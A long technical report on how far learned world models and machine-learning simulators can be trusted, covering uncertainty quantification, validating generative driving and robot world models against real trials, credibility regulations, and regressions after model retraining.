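A world model uses its own output as its next input, so coverage for single steps is weak evidence of coverage over a long simulation. If each of ten steps had an independent 90% chance of staying inside its interval, the whole sequence would stay inside only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Errors that grow from step to step would lower that figure further.

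An analyst can carry the uncertainty forward by repeating the simulation many times. For each run, the analyst picks one network from an ensemble, adds random noise at every step and feeds the result back into the network. The spread of the final results gives the interval.

The analyst keeps the same network throughout a run because a network's mistakes repeat. Suppose each step typically adds an error of 1 millimetre. Over the warehouse simulator's 1,800 steps, independent errors would add up to about √1800 ≈ 42 millimetres, but errors that always pointed the same way would add up to 1.8 metres. If the analyst picked a new network at every step, mistakes that really repeat would partly cancel, and the interval would be far too narrow.

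The company's five networks' forecasts for 60 robots had a mean of 778 orders an hour and a standard deviation of 110. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from about 560 to 1,000, which contains the true figure of 650. The company was fortunate that its seeds led to different forecasts, because an interval based on the networks' spread can miss the truth if they all share a mistake, as in the withheld-cyclone experiment.

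Conformal prediction needs more care after the first step of a simulation, because the network's inputs are then its own outputs, which aren't exchangeable with the real inputs behind the calibration errors. The company could instead treat a whole simulated hour as one case. It would simulate 99 past hours that it had kept out of training, record the error in orders shipped for each, and use the 90th smallest as the error bound. The guarantee would then cover another hour of the same kind. This leaves a smaller sample, since two years of logs contain tens of millions of two-second steps but at most 17,520 hours. Neighbouring hours also resemble each other, so whole days might be a safer unit.

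Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of choosing the wrong unit when predicting the remaining life of aircraft engines from many readings per engine. When they kept all the readings from an engine together, split conformal prediction covered 96% of cases on new engines. When they split the readings at random, so that the same engine appeared in both training and calibration, coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90% overall and from 90% to 78% in the worst group. The model predicted engines it had trained on more accurately, so the calibration errors were smaller than the errors on new engines.

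Wu and colleagues report that most earlier nuclear studies that used a learned substitute for a slow simulation ignored the substitute's own uncertainty. Those studies calculated their uncertainty intervals for the reactor as if the substitute were perfect.

### Separating aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers want to separate the two kinds of uncertainty because they expect more data to reduce only the epistemic kind. For instance, Sandia's 2021 project on stockpile tests planned to use the split to focus testing and computing on reducible uncertainty.

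For an ensemble or a Bayesian network, the usual formula is

Var(*ŷ* | *x*) = E_*θ*[Var(*ŷ* | *x*, *θ*)] + Var_*θ*(E[*ŷ* | *x*, *θ*])

where *θ* stands for the weights of one network. The first term is the average noise the networks predict, which analysts read as aleatory uncertainty. The second is the spread of their predictions, which they read as epistemic. If three networks predict 10, 12 and 14, each with a noise variance of 4, the aleatory part is 4, the epistemic part is 8/3 ≈ 2.7 and the total is about 6.7.

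The first term also includes the networks' prediction errors. A network learns its noise estimate from the gap between its predictions and the data. If the true noise has a variance of 1 and the prediction is off by 3, the average squared gap is 1 + 3² = 10, and the network will tend to report all of it as noise. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern in their artificial problem. Where the data had almost no noise but the curve was hard to learn, the ensemble reported high aleatory uncertainty and low epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. An engineer who relied on these estimates would have stopped collecting data in a region where more data would have helped.

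Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) report in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that classifiers' estimates of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are highly correlated in practice, and that the epistemic estimate shrinks as models get larger. Part of the cause is mathematical. A finite ensemble cannot produce some combinations of the two values, and when its predictions are confident, the aleatory value must be the larger. Bigger ensembles reduce the problem. Another option is to replace the usual entropy measures with variances, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) does, citing work in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty became almost random once the data were noisy.

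*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the definitions themselves, so better estimates wouldn't answer its objection. It proves that some non-aleatory uncertainty can't be reduced by any amount of the kind of data the model will meet in use, but can be removed by a single observation of another kind. Similarly, decades of warehouse logs with 40 robots might never show how the robots behave in a serious jam, but one afternoon with extra robots could. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which measurements a team can make.

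The split still has defenders. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that many of the competing measures fit into a single breakdown of a model's expected loss, so they need not contradict one another. This makes the measures more coherent but does not make them better evidence, because the term that connects the breakdown to the real world generally requires knowing the truth, and the terms a team can compute come from the model alone.

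This weakens PCMM's level 2 for an assessor. Any ensemble can meet the requirement to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the formula always returns two numbers. A better requirement would be to list the sources each number includes and, to answer Sandia's question about which sources a team can reduce, name the measurement that would reduce them. Jiménez and colleagues also advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for systematic error, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

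### What should earn levels 1, 2 and 3

Checked coverage in the context of use should replace the choice of method as the main criterion. No method in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark was reliable enough under a hard shift to deserve a level for its name alone. The change would also suit PCMM, which doesn't prescribe methods. The levels might look like this:

| Level | Evidence about the network's stated uncertainty |
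|---|---|
| 0 | Predictions come without intervals, or nobody has checked the intervals. |
| 1 | The team reports coverage and width on a random held-out set, and lists the sources of uncertainty its method leaves out. |
| 2 | The team checks coverage on whole engines, sites or simulated runs that it kept out of training and calibration, including the worst subgroup. The intervals concern the quantity the decision depends on. |
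| 3 | Independent reviewers confirm coverage on fresh data from the context of use, including its most extreme conditions. The system flags or declines cases unlike those they tested. |

At levels 2 and 3, the project should set in advance how wide an interval can be and still be useful. Otherwise, a team could pass by making its intervals very wide. An interval from 560 to 1,000 orders an hour may contain the true rate, but it is too wide to help the warehouse company decide whether 20 more robots are worth buying.

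A team needs 29 independent test cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. For 99% coverage it needs 299, which may be more than are available if each case is a whole simulated day or a whole engine. A project with few cases would have to accept a lower stated probability or a lower level.

The choice of method matters more where nobody can check coverage, as with projections of the Humboldt Glacier in 2100. Modellers could hold back the most recent observations and test the intervals on them, but this might support only level 2 and could not support level 3. For the rest of the century, they should prefer a method whose intervals widen with distance from the data, as a Gaussian process's do, and show how much the interval changes under other plausible kernels.

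## How can a learned world model be validated as a simulator?

A learned world model becomes a simulator when people use it to test something else, usually a policy (the program that chooses the actions of a robot or vehicle). An error in the model can then lead to a wrong conclusion about the policy's safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A simulator that is more benign than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that adds failures of its own creates false alarms. False confidence is the more serious problem because it can put a dangerous car on the road, whereas false alarms mostly waste engineers' time.

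### Running a policy inside a model

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the test formally. At each step, the policy π takes an image *o*, sometimes the robot's own state *s*, and an instruction *l*, and returns an action *a* = π(*o*, *s*, *l*). The world model then generates the next image, which would come from the camera on a real robot, and the policy computes its next action from that image. After the last step, a person or another AI model watches the video and judges whether the robot completed the task. Repeating the test many times gives a simulated success rate, which developers can compare with the real robot's.

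Developers can also compare the model's single predictions or whole trajectories with existing recordings, which doesn't require running the robot again. But a model that matches the recordings well may still give a wrong evaluation of the policy. Drawing a cup 3 millimetres out of place hardly changes the image but may make the gripper miss, while a badly wrong background may not affect the grasp.

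A driving system can plan paths that closely match recorded ones and still drive badly in simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared systems' path error, measured against recorded paths, with their driving scores in a simulator that responded to their actions. The rank correlation was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from zero. One system, UniAD, had almost the smallest path error and the second-worst driving score. A broader score from the NAVSIM benchmark predicted driving scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found almost no correlation between path error and driving performance.

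### How a one-step error grows

Small errors in single predictions can build up because the model's output becomes its next input. Suppose that from any real state, the model's next state is within *ε* of the true one. Suppose also that the model has Lipschitz constant *L*, which means that if two starting states differ by *d*, the model's predictions from them differ by at most *Ld*. At each step, the model stretches the existing error by at most *L* and adds at most *ε*:

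*e*_(*t*+1) ≤ *L e_t* + *ε*

If the simulation starts in the correct state, the error is at most *ε* after one step, *ε*(1 + *L*) after two, and after *T* steps

*e_T* ≤ *ε*(1 + *L* + … + *L*^(*T*−1)) = *ε*(*L^T* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

For *L* = 1 the sum is simply *Tε*. For *L* below 1 it never exceeds *ε*/(1 − *L*). With a one-step error of 1 centimetre and ten steps per second, the limits are:

| *L* | After 1 second | After 5 seconds |
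|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 15.9 cm | 11.6 m |

When the policy reacts to the generated images, *L* describes the model and policy together. A policy that steers back to the middle of the lane can lower *L*, and one that overreacts can raise it. In a grasp or a collision, *L* can briefly be very large, because a tiny difference in position determines whether the robot holds the object or drops it.

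The formula gives a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. It also requires *ε* to hold in every state the real system would reach under the policy being tested. A low average error on held-out logs can't show this if the logs came from other drivers.

### Observed and imposed actions

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) centers its argument on this problem with actions. Engineers ordinarily test a policy they don't yet trust in a simulator they have validated against physics or recorded data. But when the simulator is a generative world model, it is itself an unverified product of training.

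Such a model usually learns from logs in which human drivers or earlier policies chose the actions. It learns *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*), the distribution of the next observation *o*′ given the current observation *o* and the action *a*, as it occurred under those choices. A new policy may choose actions that the logs rarely or never contain, and the model has to extrapolate their effects. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. For example, drivers almost never steer into oncoming traffic, so a model can't learn from their logs what the other cars would do. Some developers add deliberately bad driving from a conventional simulator, but the model then also learns that simulator's errors.

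The model can be wrong even for actions that are common in the logs. The distribution *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*) is an observational prediction of what tends to follow when someone chooses an action, but testing a policy requires an interventional prediction of what would follow if the policy imposed the action. The two predictions differ when drivers react to something the logs don't record.

Suppose 10% of the roads in the logs are icy, and drivers can feel the ice but it isn't visible on camera. On ice, 90% of drivers brake gently and 10% brake hard. Elsewhere, 10% brake gently and 90% brake hard. Gentle braking on ice causes a skid 20% of the time, and hard braking on ice causes one 60% of the time. Nobody skids elsewhere.

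| Braking | Share that skids in the logs | Share that would skid if every car braked this way |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 10% | 2% |
| Hard | 0.7% | 6% |

Half the clips of gentle braking in the logs come from icy roads, which makes gentle braking look dangerous. A world model that matched these logs perfectly would make hard braking look about 14 times safer than gentle braking, when it is three times as dangerous, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

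*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) applies a well-known result from causal inference to simulators. Without further assumptions, no amount of logged data can prove that a simulator correctly predicts the effects of actions, unless everyone in the data took the same actions. Choosing actions at random, as in a clinical trial, is one way to avoid this problem. The problem also does not arise if the recorded state and action fully determine what happens next, which may be true of some machines but not of traffic.

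Another solution is to use logs from an automated car that records everything its policy uses to choose actions, so that unrecorded ice can't influence its decision to brake. The policy would still need to vary its actions enough to include the ones being tested.

For ordinary logs, Cornish and colleagues propose trying to prove the simulator wrong. In the example, drivers brake hard in 82% of clips, and 0.6% of all clips show a skid after hard braking. If everyone had braked hard, the share of skids would have been between 0.6%, if none of the other 18% had skidded, and 18.6%, if all of them had. A simulator that predicted 30% would therefore be wrong, whatever the hidden causes. But the world model's prediction of 0.7% would pass, as would its prediction of 10% for gentle braking, where the range is 1.8% to 83.8%. The method rarely rejects a correct simulator but can miss a serious mistake.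 Cornish and colleagues narrow the ranges by also using observations made between actions, and have tested a simulator of human physiology this way against intensive-care records.

### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, adapted from existing practice for accrediting simulators. A model may not skip a level.

| Level | What developers must show | Value of the model's verdict |
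|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and stable | None |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | None yet |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and up to a stated length of simulation; the system detects and refuses other inputs | Valid inside those limits |
| L3, failure-attributable | A method calibrated on real failures separates the simulator's mistakes from the policy's | The same, with failures outside the limits visible |
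| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated and real outcomes correlate inside the limits | Counts as safety evidence |

They tested the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips, split equally among eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping, and a separate network estimated which manoeuvre each generated video showed and what path the car took. Vista's videos were slightly more realistic on the standard measure, scoring 151 against Epona's 159 (lower is better), but Vista was the worse simulator for testing a policy. It carried out the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, against 54% for Epona and 12.5% for guessing, and its average path error was about twice as large, at 4.56 metres against 2.35.

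Both models passed L1, which only requires a model to do better than guessing. This is a weak requirement, since Vista met it while showing the wrong manoeuvre two-thirds of the time.

For part of L2, Oefinger and colleagues measured how long each model's average path error stayed within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane. Vista's error stayed within that limit for 1.6 seconds and Epona's for 3.2. The errors grew roughly linearly, as in the formula when *L* is close to 1, and the much faster growth that the formula allows did not appear over these few seconds.

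Even these limits are generous, because they average the error over every moment up to the limit. If that average grows linearly, the error at the final moment is about twice the average, here around 3.4 metres. Some of that error may lie along the road rather than across it, but a car 3.4 metres too far forward could still hit the one ahead. The test also compared the videos with the commanded path, not with a real car's motion, and did not check whether the models could reject unfamiliar inputs, so neither model reached L2.

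The ladder is still an initial proposal. Oefinger and colleagues derived its levels from first principles and by analogy, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the levels are sufficient or in the right order.

### Sampling the gap with new experiments

A team can measure the gap between a generative world model and reality by choosing starting scenes at random, running the same policy in both, and counting how often the verdicts differ. If the verdicts matched in all of 300 independent pairs, the team could say with 95% confidence that the two disagree in fewer than 1% of such cases. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap "immeasurable" because the model produces futures for which no recording exists. This is true of any one generated future, but it can't be true of the gap as a whole, or nobody could measure the correlation that L4 requires.

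*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) shows the value of real-world trials. The researchers used simulation to choose where to test, then measured a real vehicle there. The greatest sideways angle was similar in both, at 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 in simulation. But the real vehicle reached only 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation, and the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of the real roll. The researchers found this defect only by comparing the simulated results with the real measurements.

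Real trials can also correct the simulator's results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with *n* scenes that have both a real result *F* and a simulated result *G*, and add *k* scenes that have only a simulated result. They estimate the real average as

*μ̂* = mean(*F*) + *β* [mean(*G*, extra scenes) − mean(*G*, paired scenes)]

The extra scenes show whether the paired ones happened to be unusually easy or hard, and *β* sets how much to adjust for this. A simulator that is always wrong by the same amount causes no error, because the amount cancels in the brackets. With the best *β*, the variance of the estimate is

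(1/*n*) [1 − *ρ*² *k*/(*k* + *n*)] Var(*F*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. If *ρ* is near 1 and *k* is large, the team needs far fewer real trials. If *ρ* is near 0, the simulator adds almost nothing, and the method gives it almost no weight.

Luo and colleagues measured how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.99, so 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation over 200 paired trials was only 0.07, so using the simulator's results directly saved no real trials. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a correction that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, so 145 pairs could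 match the precision of 200 real trials, though that count excludes the 50 pairs used for training.

The approach is limited for safety purposes because it estimates averages, not rare worst cases, and assumes that the trials are random draws from the conditions of use. All the driving data came from a single policy, so a team with a new policy should collect new pairs. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of road testing. A team can therefore measure the gap for common events in places where it can run trials, but can't directly measure the gap for fatal crashes.

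### Robot policies in video models

Paired trials are easiest to run with tabletop robot arms, and researchers have run many since 2025. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that the video model in its WorldGym system preserved the ranking of different policies. The model imitated the arm's movements well but had trouble with the objects the arm touched.

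Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of the largest comparisons in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They adapted the video generator Veo to a two-armed robot and compared it with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

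The researchers then used an image editor to change the background, add small or large toys as distractions, or replace the object the robot had to handle. They rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables, which made the gap measurable. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance the most and distractions the least. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates, but with only four kinds of change, this is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

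*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the two measures that most of these studies use: the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). To calculate MMRV, researchers find the largest real difference in success rate between each policy and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. They then average these differences across all policies, so 0 means a perfect ranking. Neither measure penalises a consistent bias. If three policies really succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time and the simulator gives 45%, 30% and 15%, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. Such a simulator is good enough for choosing the best policy, but not for deciding whether that policy is safe.

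The direction of the bias also varies. Veo made the tasks look harder than they were, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them look easier. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause of excessive optimism is that world models often generate a successful ending for a failed grasp. Extra training to prevent this cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the true outcomes came from a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

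*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983 across six policies. However, its model received each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies could not react to the generated images. If those actions came from the real sessions, they contained clues about the outcome, since a robot that reaches for a cup a second time has probably just missed it. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) avoids this problem by having three policies choose every action based on generated frames, on 17 tasks. It also tests its automated judge on 48 real episodes with known outcomes, which is useful because a lenient judge could make any policy look good.

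*PlayWorld* (2026) compares how policies fail as well as their success rates, which can expose a model that gets the right number of failures for the wrong reasons.

| Study | Comparison | Agreement | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 policies, over 1,600 real trials | Accurate ranking; correlation 0.86 across changed scenes | Success rates too low; 8-second episodes |
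| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy | Correlation 0.88 | A real rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 policies on 3 tasks, 5 real and 11 simulated trials each | Better ranking than an earlier model | Very few real trials; tasks look too easy |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 matched sessions each | Correlation 0.983, MMRV 0.002 | Policies don't react to the generated video |
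| *DreamTrue* | 4 policies, 240 action sequences | Rank correlation 0.94 | No real robot |

These results may not hold for a new policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The risk grows when developers use the simulator to pick the best of many policies, because they will tend to pick policies that it overrates.

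A safer use of the model is to look for dangers in simulation and confirm them in reality. Choromanski and colleagues had Veo simulate hazardous scenes. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The real robot did both when the researchers staged the scenes with props. Such trials can rule out false alarms, but they don't reveal dangers that never appeared in the simulation.

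### Driving simulators

Less public evidence of this kind exists for driving. The simulator that Luo and colleagues tested reconstructs scenes from recorded drives, so engineers can check much of its output against the recordings. *Cam2Sim* (2026), which also uses reconstruction, compared one driving system's paths in reality, in an ordinary simulator and in a reconstructed scene. The reconstructed scene gave paths closer to the real ones than the ordinary simulator did, but the comparison used only three runs in each setting, and the paper calls the results preliminary. Oefinger and colleagues exclude reconstructions from their standard because they consider generative models, which invent new futures, a harder problem.

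Waymo (2026) describes using a generative model to prepare its driving system for rare events through large-scale simulation. Wayve's GAIA-3 generates test scenes for driving software, and early studies show its results closely mirroring real driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. These are the companies' own accounts, and a claim that results closely mirror real driving is hard to assess without knowing the number of real drives and the size of the disagreements. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the UK government. EVMagz reports that the project aims to establish whether generative world models can support formal safety evaluation.

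Wider research on driving simulators has a similar gap. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 94% reported measurement or validation. But only 61 combined different kinds of measures, such as sensor images and safety outcomes, and these did not establish which differences change a test's verdict. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use.

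### Credibility rules for virtual driving tests

In the EU, a manufacturer that uses simulation to help gain approval for a fully automated vehicle must show that the simulation is credible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026, contains this requirement. Part 4 of its Annex III gives principles for assessing a "virtual toolchain", the set of simulation tools used in the tests, and specifies the documents a manufacturer must supply.

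The assessment is much like PCMM. Manufacturers document how they manage the tools and their data, and what the tools can and can't represent. They then verify the code, estimate numerical errors, test sensitivity to inputs and compare the results with physical tests. The simulation has to suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems has an annex with almost the same title. These systems help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. For full automation, UNECE's *ADS* (2024) proposed turning the UN's earlier guidelines into similar provisions for a planned regulation.

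It is unclear whether the EU rule covers learned simulators. The headings of the Commission's Part 4 don't mention them, but the term "virtual toolchain" is broad enough to include them. A manufacturer that submitted a video model could compare its output with physical tests, but estimating its numerical errors would be difficult for the same reason as in PCMM's solution verification. Oefinger and colleagues argue that all existing procedures assume a physics-based simulator, and report that nobody has applied any of these procedures to a generative world model. A 2024 white paper from the engineering body IEEE lists world models as an emerging simulation technology but, according to Oefinger and colleagues, gives no criteria for accepting their results.

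*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to credibility, including the EU rule, and finds that they rely largely on what developers report about their own models, with few ways for anyone else to verify it. This problem also applies to conventional simulators, but it matters more for a learned simulator because an inspector can't read its assumptions from its equations. An approval authority could avoid this problem by choosing the starting scenes itself, keeping them secret until the manufacturer had submitted its simulated results, and then having an independent laboratory run the real trials.

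## Does a credibility rating survive retraining?

A credibility rating belongs to one version of a model in one context of use. Once a team changes the weights, much of the evidence behind the rating describes a model that nobody is running any more, even if the new one keeps the name and has a better test score. How much evidence survives depends on what changed. There are four common cases:

- The team trains new weights on new data, usually a larger or more recent set.
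- The team fine-tunes the model, which means continuing from the old weights on a smaller, more specific dataset.
- Someone changes the data pipeline, for example by replacing a camera or rounding the inputs differently, and leaves the weights alone.
- The model stays the same and the world changes around it.

The table applies these to Sandia's elements for machine learning. Evidence "carries over" if the old result still stands. The team can restore evidence marked "repeat" by running the same kind of test again. Evidence "expires" if the old test data no longer represent the world, so the team has to collect new observations before testing again.

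| Element | New weights from new data | Fine-tuning | Changed data pipeline | Unchanged model, changed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data representation | Records of retained data carry over; repeat the other checks | Records of the original data carry over; repeat all checks for the new set | Records of the raw data carry over; repeat the comparison with live inputs | Provenance carries over; evidence of representativeness expires |
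| Domain awareness | Laws built into the design carry over; repeat tests of learned relationships | As for new weights | Carries over if every input keeps its meaning and units | Physical laws carry over; learned habits of drivers or customers may expire |
| Code and solution evaluation | Software tests carry over if the code is the same; repeat the retraining tests | As for new weights | Results for the model carry over; repeat tests of the pipeline | Carries over |
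| Explainability | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat on a sample | Carries over for familiar inputs; repeat for new kinds |
| Validation | Repeat, on cases outside both training sets | Repeat, including tasks missing from the new data | Repeat on the whole system | Expires |
| Uncertainty quantification | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Expires |

Validation never carries over to a retrained model. If a team adds last year's test cases to this year's training set, it also needs fresh cases to validate the result, because the model has already trained on the old ones.

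### Why retraining is not like a software patch

When engineers patch a simulation, they can usually work out which results should change. A correction to the friction term should not affect a test case without friction. Some patches have wide effects. For example, a new boundary condition can alter the pressure everywhere in a flow, but the equations still determine what the new answer should be.

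Training doesn't keep outputs separate in this way, because the same weights produce all of them. Even a straight line shows the effect. Suppose three measurements at *x* = 0, 1 and 2 give *y* = 0, 1 and 2. The line *y* = *x* fits them perfectly. If a fourth measurement at *x* = 3 gives *y* = 6, the least-squares line becomes *y* = 1.9*x* − 0.6. Its predictions at the first three points are −0.6, 1.3 and 3.2, which are all wrong, although the measurements there haven't changed.

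In a network, suppose one training step corrects an error *e* on a new example *x*′. To a first approximation, with squared error and step size *η*, the output for any other input *x* changes by

Δ*f*(*x*) ≈ −*η e* ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

where ∇*f* is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The change is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, and nobody designs a network so that they are. A team that adds a thousand clips of rain can therefore change what the model predicts in sunshine.

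### Right before the update, wrong after it

The clearest sign of this is the regression error, or negative flip, which is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the warehouse company from the earlier example retrains its network and counts a prediction as correct if it is within 20 centimetres. On 10,000 test cases, accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. The new network corrects 300 of the old one's errors but gets 200 cases wrong that the old one got right, so half of its 400 errors are new.

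It matters where the 200 regressions fall. If 100 test cases involve a blocked aisle and 40 of the regressions are among them, accuracy on those cases could drop from 95% to 55% while the overall score improves. Planners who had learned when to trust the old network would then rely on the new one in the wrong situations.

Measured regression rates vary widely. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied image classifiers, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied real releases of small open language models. Yan and colleagues report regressions as a share of all cases. The table converts their figures to a share of the cases the old model got right, which is the measure Sheng and Lu use.

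| Update | Change in accuracy, points | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, same design and data, trained again | about 0 | 9.2% |
| Image classifier, twice as much data | +4.9 | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3, school mathematics | +3.1 | 2.6% (31 of 1,196) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3, programming | +1.2 | 12.0% (15 of 125) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, multiple-choice questions | −0.6 | 29.1% (277 of 951) |
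| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, harder mathematics | +1.8 | 55.2% (248 of 449) |

The first row shows seed variance in individual cases. Some of the larger losses are probably correct guesses that weren't repeated after an update. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and updates turned 29% to 47% of their correct answers into wrong ones.

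Fine-tuning doesn't prevent regressions. Yan and colleagues still found them when the new classifier started from the old one's weights, and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate after fine-tuning a pretrained model on the old and new data together. Adding classes makes the problem worse. When Yan and colleagues went from 500 classes to 1,000, 8% of all test images from the original 500 flipped from right to wrong. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), extra classes narrow the margins between neighbouring classes, so a slight shift in a boundary can overturn even a confident answer.

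Changing a pipeline can cause regressions even when the weights stay the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) tested a system that looks up passages and passes them to a language model, replacing only the search component. For 125 to 156 of 6,484 questions, depending on the replacement, the new search missed relevant passages that the old one had found. Only 15% to 21% of those misses turned a right answer into a wrong one, mostly because the system had already answered the rest of the affected questions wrongly. Testing the search component alone would have overstated the damage, which is why the table requires validation of the whole system.

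None of these studies used a world model, whose predictions are mostly continuous. *MUSCLE* (2024) found regression rates that reached more than 60% in language-model updates. Regressions were especially common on summarisation, where the score is continuous and picks up small changes. A team that rates a world model should therefore decide beforehand how much worse a prediction must get to count as a regression.

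Developers can reduce regressions by penalising the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight where the old one was right. In Yan and colleagues' repeated training run, this cut regressions from 6.4% to 2.4% of all cases, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. That seems worthwhile for a model whose users rely on its past behaviour. Catching regressions after release is harder. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's outputs, and found that no single sign worked across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.

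### The FDA's change control plans

If every retraining needed a new application, manufacturers would have a strong reason to leave old models in use. In December 2022, the US Congress wrote an alternative into medical device law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in the original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes later without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

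- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance the device should have afterwards.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

For example, the maker of a fracture predictor might plan to retrain it every year on scans from new hospitals and promise to release the new version only if it meets a stated accuracy in each age group. The FDA wants test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

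Plans are for changes that would otherwise need a new submission because they could affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, manufacturers follow the ordinary record-keeping rules. Healthcare Dive explains that a change under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. The guidance covers models that people update by hand and models that update themselves.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that it also covers labelling and changes that still trigger a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers are using the plans. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices equivalent to one already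 on sale, de novo classification for those without an equivalent, and premarket approval for the highest-risk devices.

The best feature of a plan is that the manufacturer commits to its pass marks before it sees the new model's results. But the FDA is approving a procedure for producing models, and D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests showed that models from the same procedure can behave quite differently. A plan is therefore only as good as the tests it requires of each version. If the only criterion is average accuracy, the retrained warehouse network passes despite its 200 regressions. A plan could also cap regressions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that treats an update as a search for the best model whose regression rate is zero or below a set limit.

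### Approval on condition of retesting

The FDA's plans deal with changes a manufacturer intends to make. Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, focus more on unintended changes. They argue that a developer must reassess a learned model whenever the conditions of use differ from those of its tests, because the model may lack an input that matters, like the drug dose in the earlier example.

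They propose that regulators authorise a learned model for a narrow context of use on condition that the developer retests it periodically. The new test sets should come from very different settings, to help expose any unknown bias. They add that periodic retesting might also be advisable for physics-based models that leave out much of human biology.

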